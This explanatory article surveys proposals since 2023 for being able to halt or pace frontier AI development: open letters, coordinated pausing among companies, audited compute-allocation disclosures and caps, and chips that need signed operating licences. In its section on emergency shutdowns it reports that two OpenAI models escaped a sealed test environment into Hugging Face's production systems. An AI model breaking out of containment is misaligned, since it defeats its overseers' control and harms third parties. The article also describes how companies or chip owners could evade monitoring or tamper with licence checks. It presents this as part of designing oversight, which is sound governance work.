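# Off-switch and halt-readiness proposals for frontier AI since 2023

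## What does it mean to be ready to halt frontier AI?

Halt readiness means having the technical, legal and institutional means to stop the advance of frontier AI before anyone has decided to use them. Frontier AI is the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups, think tanks, legislators and AI company staff have published plans for halt readiness. They disagree about who should hold the controls and what should trigger a halt. Some want a halt as soon as possible, while others hope never to need one. They all believe that a government that decided tomorrow to stop frontier development worldwide would have no reliable way to do it.

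*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the dangers that might lead governments to halt frontier AI: loss of human control over AI systems, malicious uses such as designing biological weapons, war between states racing for advantage, and extreme concentration of power. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect that AI far beyond human ability would, by default, lead to human extinction. Many who support readiness do not share that forecast, and a government worried only about terrorism or cyberattacks could want much the same tools.

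### Two letters

The best-known early campaign called for an immediate halt. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The nonprofit wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

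In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that the pause would affect very few developers and spare general AI research and products already on the market. It suggested interpreting "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used in training, which is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

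The letter also called for several things to be built, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and a system of audits. Most of these would help with a later halt. The institute wanted this work to go on alongside the pause but conceded that it would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would direct political will towards the work, but the laboratories did not pause.

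On July 28, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to build better ones. The signatories write that the leading companies think they may be close to it, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and the means of slowing everyone together do not yet exist.

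The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.

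These signatories are senior, but they are a small share of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduces a launch-day count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

The letter does not request a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters won so many signatures by separating preparation from action and by choosing the word "pacing"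 over "pause" or "shutdown". The comments he collected support this, since they show that people with different views on stopping signed the letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

They could do so partly because the text commits them to little. Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2026 letter sets no threshold, minimum length or starting date, and it does not say what the tools are or who would decide to use them. Critics replied within a day that China would not wait and that the companies could simply stop.

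### Why preparation became a goal of its own

The case for first building the tools to monitor and enforce a pause is nearly as old as the call for a pause. In *What's in a Pause?*, posted on September 16, 2023, as part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the policy researcher David Manheim (2023) argued that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, much less enforce it, even if most parties agreed to one. He added that a single company or country that announced a halt would not be credible without assurances, and would give its least responsible rivals an advantage. He also warned that companies might use a voluntary six-month pause as cover to carry on as before, delaying their releases a little.

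Manheim argued that governments would be too late to respond to the danger if they waited for everyone to agree about it before preparing. He wanted each major country to build the capacity to monitor AI systems, settle its legal authority to ban or restrict some of them, and set a timetable for an international moratorium. He also proposed that every country immediately pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. Because the ban would take effect by default, companies that wanted to keep building would have a reason to help create that body, but no country passed such a law.

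Manheim mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a pause was unenforceable in 2023, but the signatories of the 2026 letter, who know the companies from inside, say much the same about 2026. The Future of Life Institute had a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards. The Asilomar conference of 1975 then drew up rules under which the research resumed. This is decent evidence that scientists can hold to a voluntary pause, but weaker evidence that companies with investors to satisfy and competitors a few months behind can do the same.

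A different answer to Manheim is that the right kind of pause may not need an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the same debate, describes a version in which the leading laboratory uses its lead over competitors to do safety work when the time is right. In theory one company could do this alone, but it would need a lead, and outsiders would have to trust it to choose the right time.

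### Off switch, halt, pacing and emergency shutdown

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term *off switch* for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt AI development on demand. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, clarified for Canadian parliamentarians that this means the capability to severely restrict the development, deployment and spread of the most powerful general systems if the political will exists. Building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development, he explained, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. For example, a country would have an off switch if it knew where its AI chips were, had a statute under which it could forbid large training runs, and had an agency that had practised doing so, even while all its data centres were running normally.

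A *halt* is an enforced stop to the advance of frontier capabilities. If governments forbade all training above a fixed size, for example, existing chatbots would still answer questions and hospitals would keep their image-reading software, but no company would be allowed to build a stronger model. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the Barnett and Scher report, many AI activities would probably remain legal even during a long moratorium, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine. The halt Barnett and Scher propose is slightly stricter than the one in the example, because it covers the deployment of frontier systems as well as their development. It would last until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades.

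*Pacing* is deliberate control over how fast frontier AI advances. A regulator that let the largest permitted training run double once a year, regardless of what companies could afford, would be pacing the frontier. If it cut the permitted growth to zero, that would be a halt.

An *emergency shutdown* deals with one system or data centre that is causing or threatening harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted one of the two, an unreleased model, and restricted researchers' access to it. This took one model out of use but did not limit what other companies could train. By then, Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its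 own tests.

Having the equipment is only part of being ready. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan with a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, divides the work into governance, enforcement and verification, and compares them to the parts of an income tax system. Legislators define taxable income, employers withhold the tax from wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. The counterparts for AI would be a limit on the size of training runs, chips or licences that block larger ones, and inspections of computing logs and supply chains. Without enforcement, developers can ignore the limit. Without inspections, they can break it in secret, and if the limit is unclear, inspectors have nothing to check against. By this standard, a country that has lockable chips but no law, or a law but no inspectors, is not ready.

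Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. MIRI accordingly advises governments to start with the off switch wherever a halt is not yet politically feasible. But "uncontroversial" is too strong. Barnett and Scher want the switch because they want a halt, which they prefer to the three other courses they compare, and anyone who thinks a halt would be a disaster has some reason to resist tools that make it easy. The tools would also have drawbacks even while unused. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require far more invasive measures and might be impossible.

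### Why most plans work through computing

Barnett and colleagues regard computing hardware as the main point at which governments can intervene, and most other planners agree, because developers rely on it to make models. In *training*, many thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's stored numbers, its *weights*, until its predictions improve. *Post-training* is a further round that shapes the model after its main training. In *inference*, the weights stay fixed and the model answers questions or carries out tasks. Barnett and colleagues want authorities to be able to restrict each of the three, because the dangerous step may differ from case to case.

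Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP. The similar-looking term FLOPS means operations per second and describes the speed of hardware. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, regulatory proposals often call for closer scrutiny of any run above 10²⁵ FLOP and any cluster of chips faster than 10²⁰ FLOPS. A cluster of exactly that speed, working without any losses, would complete the run in

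10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours. Real runs use perhaps 40 percent of the rated speed, which stretches this to nearly three days. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that serves as a unit of measurement in several plans, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cluster would contain some 100,000 of them. One H100 on its own would need more than 300 years.

Training a frontier model is hard to hide because the chips fill large data centres and draw a great deal of electricity. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips of an older type at about 10,000 dollars each, or about 250 million dollars for the chips alone.

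Chip factories are even easier to find. Barnett and colleagues count only dozens of highly advanced chip plants in the world. PauseAI says a modern one costs 10 to 20 billion dollars and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of modern AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. SMIC in China does make some AI chips without ASML's best machines, though with low yields. Even so, a government has a short list of places to inspect or restrict, which it would not have for software, because anyone can copy software.

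Training size is an indirect measure of danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend it mainly on the grounds that testing for dangerous capabilities can reveal only the dangers testers think to look for, whereas a regulator can count training operations before the model exists. But better methods keep lowering the amount of computing a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. They propose that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computing.

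The larger difficulty is that a finished model needs far less hardware than its training did. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Producing one token of output afterwards takes about 2 × N. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data:

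- training takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations;
- one token of output takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10¹¹ operations.

Training thus takes as much arithmetic as writing 30 trillion tokens. At one byte per weight, the finished model occupies 200 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three chips can hold the model, and an ordinary server with eight can run it comfortably. Serving millions of customers or running thousands of copies at once to do AI research would still take vast numbers of chips, but a thief or a terrorist group may need only one copy.

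Controls on chips are therefore much more effective before a dangerous model exists than after. Barnett and colleagues write that once such a model exists, authorities would have to focus on inference, and restrictions on training would matter less. If the model's weights have leaked or the developer has published them, stopping people from using it becomes very hard. For this reason, most of the plans they examined combine control of computing with security for model weights and limits on open release.

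### The main proposals since 2023

Proposals differ widely on who or what would restrain frontier AI. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) relies on developers, who would stop certain work whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities and notify their competitors, who would stop too. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes national licensing, followed by a treaty that would prevent superintelligence for two decades. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) relies on hardware-enforced computing limits and heavier legal liability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) predicts that rival states will restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

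Barnett and colleagues also propose an emergency response that leads into worldwide monitoring of computing, and a global halt to AI chip production, which a single state might impose as a last resort. The Next Web reports that US Representative Ted Lieu has linked the 2026 letter to a proposed AI "kill-switch" bill.

PauseAI has made both kinds of demand. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for an immediate pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In its later readiness plan, PauseAI still wants a pause but admits that no pause button exists yet. It asks governments to design chip firmware that can restrict use, require chip designers to adopt it, create a licensing authority to hold the cryptographic keys, locate existing AI chips, and invest in tamper-proof hardware.

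| Year | Author | Type of body | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit | AI companies; governments if the companies did not |
| 2023 | Manheim | Individual researcher | National governments, then an international regulator |
| 2023 | Alaga and Schuett | Research centre | AI companies |
| 2024 | Miotti and colleagues | Campaign group | National governments, then states by treaty |
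| 2024 | PauseAI | Campaign group | National governments, then states together |
| 2025 | Aguirre | Nonprofit | Governments and chip makers |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Research nonprofit, with co-authors from industry | Rival states |
| 2025 | Barnett and Scher | Research nonprofit | States by international agreement |
| 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Independent researchers and a campaign group | Governments, chip makers, AI companies and international bodies |
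| 2025 | Barnett and colleagues | Research nonprofit | States together; one state alone as a last resort |
| 2025 | PauseAI | Campaign group | Governments and chip designers |
| 2026 | Lieu | Legislator | US Congress |
| 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | AI company employees | US government, within an international effort |

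## What could AI companies prepare among themselves?

AI companies could prepare for a halt without waiting for a new law, and researchers have published two detailed plans. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research centre, proposed coordinated pausing, in which developers stop together after a failed test. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that each company publish audited accounts of how it uses its chips. A company could then prove that it was moving chips away from building stronger models.

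### A pause that starts with a failed test

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and the other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models. The first developer then finds out why the model failed and makes it safer. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

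Besides pausing training, developers would stop deploying the failed model and others like it, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and hold back related research so that nobody could copy the result. Participants therefore could not publish the weights of frontier models.

Suppose company A discovers halfway through a training run that its model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid. A stops the run, isolates the model from the internet and tightens security against theft. Company B is training a model of similar size and design, so B stops too, even though its model has passed every test so far. Company C, which makes much smaller models, carries on. Before A restarts, its model may have to pass harder and more varied tests than the one it failed, since Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher threshold for resuming than for pausing.

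B's duty to stop depends on what counts as a "similar" model, but Alaga and Schuett do not define this or say how dangerous a capability must be to count as a failure. They want pauses to be rare because a pause is so intrusive, but a test that misses a real danger defeats the purpose. They cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This strongly supports A stopping, but the survey question did not cover whether B should stop too.

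### Who would make the companies stop?

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who holds the power.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the others | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Developers, by publishing results | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract | Auditor | The developer concerned | Other developers, through penalties | Developers together |
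| Shared auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor |
| Legal requirement | Auditor | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |

The voluntary version requires little more than companies routinely publishing test results before release, so that outsiders can raise concerns. Alaga and Schuett consider it the easiest of the four to achieve, but also the worst. Money, prestige or national interest could outweigh public pressure, and a company that runs its own tests can run them so that its models pass.

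Under a contract, the companies would commission outside tests, promise to notify one another and pay a penalty if they failed to pause. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes. The paper expresses doubt that developers would sign, and a company that did sign could still pay the penalty and keep training. To discourage this, the paper suggests tying the penalty to revenue. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

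Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising. Every developer would authorise the same organisation to test its frontier models, warn the others and decide when work could resume. The tests and thresholds would be the same for everyone. But a pause could cost a company billions of dollars, and companies may refuse to give one auditor that much power, especially if their main competitors stay out. Some tests are also dangerous, because the tester has to elicit the harmful behaviour. If each company chose its own auditor instead, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, or a leader might declare a false alarm to hold back its rivals. To counter this, Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers.

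Outside testers would struggle to do this job today. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a tester who wanted to check whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws. To do so responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that a model's public release is no longer the important barrier to harm, and some testers want to examine models during training. OpenAI's July breach supports his point, because one of the two models that escaped was unreleased.

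Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require both the tests and the pause, because otherwise no democratic government would take part in the decision. But they expect legislation to be slow, companies to lobby for weaker rules, and regulators to face pressure to be lenient.

### Why competition law gets in the way

When competitors agree to stop making a product, they look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and makes them void. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits conduct that unreasonably restrains trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public interest as a defence if they find an arrangement anticompetitive.

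They suggest several ways around the problem. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. A developer that found a dangerous capability could announce the finding without mentioning a pause, or an auditor could pass on the news so that the companies don't communicate directly. The companies should also avoid sharing commercial secrets, limiting output in a way that lets them profit, or punishing a developer that refuses to join.

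These precautions would reduce the scheme's legal risk but also make it less effective. A company that cannot discuss pausing with its rivals has less reason to trust that they will stop, and a group that cannot punish outsiders has little influence over them. A joint pause on deployment also clearly limits output, even if nobody profits from it. Alaga and Schuett say they are not antitrust experts and recommend that companies get a formal legal opinion and consult the competition authorities.

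An antitrust exemption would be more secure, but companies cannot prepare one among themselves because only the government can grant it. Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act can shield companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under that act, and the government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Publishing where the computing goes

Alaga and Schuett warn that if researchers keep improving their methods on small models while large training runs are on hold, the improvements could combine into a sudden jump when the pause ends. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project calls this build-up a "software overhang" and adds that China could steal the unused methods during the pause. Lifland therefore wants to slow the research as well as the training runs, which requires knowing how much of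 a company's computing goes to research.

The project proposes Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, regular audited reports of how a company divides its computing. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing, short of switching the chips off, needs them. The obvious way to cheat on any limit is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. For example, a rule that regulators must approve large training runs works only if they can rule out an unreported run elsewhere.

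*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how to produce the reports. The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also lists the code and data. For a model answering questions, it lists which model ran, how much text it handled and whether any of that text is used for training.

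The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It sorts the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, partly with AI and partly by hand, and estimates how much of its computing capacity is idle.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a fuller version on the proposal's own website, suggests publishing the shares every two weeks, after a third-party auditor has checked them. Each report would estimate its own error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company says do not advance capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. The reports would begin as part of the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible into financial filings or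 mandatory reports, where a false figure would bring real liability.

Unlike a joint pause, all this needs no agreement between competitors. One company could start alone.

### What a cap would move, and how much time it would buy

Reports do not slow anything by themselves. Larsen and Dean propose that companies then cap the share of computing that goes to capabilities. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing in capabilities research. A further 2 percent serves customers in ways that feed back into training, so 66 percent counts towards the cap. The company then cuts that total to 20 percent:

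| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cut frees 46 percent of the company's computing. Customers get 32 percentage points, while safeguards and non-capabilities research, which includes safety research, get 7 each. The example thus multiplies each of the three shares by about 2.7. Under a cap of 15 percent, the same proportions would give customers about 55 percent and the other two between 11 and 12 percent each.

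The starting point is realistic. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a burst of very fast progress that begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The estimate assumes that the cap takes effect about six weeks after the plan's publication, which is very optimistic, and that companies obey it.

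The result also depends on how much research slows when it loses computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If labour stayed the same, cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent would multiply the rate of progress by

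(15 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51.

Cutting computing by more than three quarters would thus slow software progress by only about half. The effect would probably be larger, because the AI systems doing the research run on the same capped chips, so the cut would also reduce research labour. But the cap limits capabilities research to a share of the company's computing, not a fixed amount, so once total computing had grown 4.4 times, the company would be doing as much capabilities research as before the cut.

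Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, and they think a year most likely won't be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether extra computing for safety has to come from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing between capabilities, safety and customers, while a regulator limits both the service that customers lose and the delay to any new capability. If development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts that chance to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also took computing from capabilities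 research, the best lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

This seriously challenges the cap if the aim is to fund more safety research. But Gan's regulator rules out long delays from the start, and the benefit depends on computing used for safety research improving protection as reliably as Gan assumes. Larsen and Dean want the cap mainly to give governments more time, which Gan's customer-funded option does not do.

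### Where both plans could fail

Neither plan can force a company to join. Alaga and Schuett concede that a single developer outside the scheme might cause severe harm. They expect public pressure on it to grow once the others have paused, and suggest that cloud providers could change their terms of service to cut off computing during a pause. That would not stop a company that owns its data centres.

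In 2023 they also thought that people exaggerated the risk of China catching up, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models for fear of the Communist Party's reaction. The last reason has become less convincing. By July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described China's openly released models as closing the gap.

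*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a better reason. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and as AI does more of the research, having more chips increasingly means making faster progress. The United States could therefore slow down somewhat without losing its lead, though Parrack says the argument might fail if China pooled its chips and American companies could not, or if export controls broke down.

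Published accounts would not slow an outsider either, but Larsen and Dean hope for a "race to the top", in which companies follow a rival that can prove it is pacing. A later law would also be quicker to write if companies had already tested the accounts. However, Larsen and Dean's cap could help a company that isn't pacing. Lifland points out that a company could use its competitors' public models to do its own AI research. If a pacing company moves a third of its chips to serving customers, a rival that isn't pacing may be one of those customers.

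Some work is hard to classify under either plan because some safety techniques also make models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alaga and Schuett would let such work continue during a pause, with limits on data, computing and how much capability it may add. Dean and Larsen would count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, though they admit that there are many edge cases.

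Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little, and do not worry about jobs that use very little computing. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to get round it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. No company could game that, but it would remove the incentive to shift computing to safety, so Westover and Sheffield propose a more complicated definition with exemptions.

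The most serious weakness of coordinated pausing is that it doesn't track computing use, so a company could stop the run that failed and secretly start another. Alaga and Schuett rely instead on whistleblowers and on giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff. A company might also have one version of a model tested and release a different one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. To catch this, Alaga and Schuett suggest that computing providers compare a digital fingerprint of the released weights with that of the tested ones.

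Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that companies will leave some computing out of the accounts or label capabilities research as something else, and they note that both can happen without intent to deceive. Companies also keep no transcripts for some customers, so an auditor cannot read what the model was doing. Dean and Larsen would require each company to state explicitly that it has no uncounted computing or mislabelled research, and would add stronger auditing, which they think could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company that reports using 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two fifths more than the cap allows.

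### What companies had promised by December 2026

The companies had gone furthest in calling for others to act. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. OpenAI has also stopped unilaterally at least once, when the July breach forced it to pause its model training, according to Altman.

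Anthropic's one specific commitment that affects its speed is to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Amodei, who also wants legislation on pacing, has proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

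A longer deployment lag could still be useful alongside a compute cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag helps more in the long term.

Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, although he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He names no test that would show this, so the decision would rest on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders. Lifland disagrees with him about pausing and wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

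For now Amodei relies partly on example to spread good practices. Quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the method but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to race as well.

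Anthropic's share-sale filing is the closest any of these companies has come to publishing its accounts. False statements in the filing have legal consequences, which Dean and Larsen recommend for such disclosures, but it does not separate safety research from capabilities research. No company promises in these statements to stop when a rival's model fails a test, or to cap the share of its computing that goes to capabilities.

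## Can a halt be enforced through the chips?

A company that breaks a promise to slow down still has working chips. If those chips needed fresh permission every week, a regulator could stop them without the company's agreement by withholding that permission. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a system of this kind in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They were mainly worried about smuggling, because chips that reach China in breach of American export controls work as well there as anywhere else, but they also had in mind future agreements to govern the training of large models.

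Under one proposal, every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a security module, a protected circuit that lets the chip run only if its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) is genuine and up to date. Where the rules require it, the chip would also need a current operating licence to run. Much of the technology is already in use. Apple's iPhones have mechanisms that block unauthorised apps, and Google uses similar ones to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

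The proposal suits halt readiness because governments could require the modules years before using them.

### How an operating licence works

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version, which a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, the licence's serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can only check signatures, not create them.

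1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks the signature, the chip's identity number and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
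5. If there is none, it shows an error message and does no computing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100, it would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or just under seven days. The owner can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the method also works on chips that have no internet connection. For this reason Petrie and others call it *offline licensing*.

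To halt a group of chips, the regulator stops issuing licences for them. The chips run until they have used up the licences their owners already hold, so weekly licences delay the halt by up to a week. Owners could lengthen the delay by saving up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences for a chip only after receiving proof that it has used its old ones.

The method is crude because a licence turns the whole chip on or off, whether the chip is being used to train a model or to run a chatbot. A regulator that wanted to stop frontier training but keep existing services running would have to decide which owners get licences, and would need another way to check what they do with their chips.

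CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator issue the licences. Petrie prefers a regulator, because a manufacturer might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Anyone who holds or steals the private key can unlock every chip. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several signatures for a licence, for example from two thirds of a group of approved regulators.

### What has to resist tampering

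An owner could try to escape the scheme by loading old firmware that has no licence check, erasing the record of used licences, copying one chip's identity onto thousands of others, or interfering with the meter. The usual defence against old firmware is a stored version number that can only go up, so that the chip rejects anything older. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has this protection. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection is probably not secure enough, and that licensing could need new chips.

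CNAS also warns that chipmakers do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. If inspectors can visit, a *tamper-evident* chip may be enough, since any attempt to open it would leave permanent marks; otherwise, the chip has to be *tamper-proof*. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to reach adequate security.

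A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would replace the single lock with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each responsible for a simple, essential job such as routing data. Each block generates a random number, waits for the authoriser to sign it, and does its job only while its own allowance lasts. That allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. The design is still only on paper, and it is aimed mainly at a secret private project with a billion dollars. Petrie treats a hostile state as a harder case.

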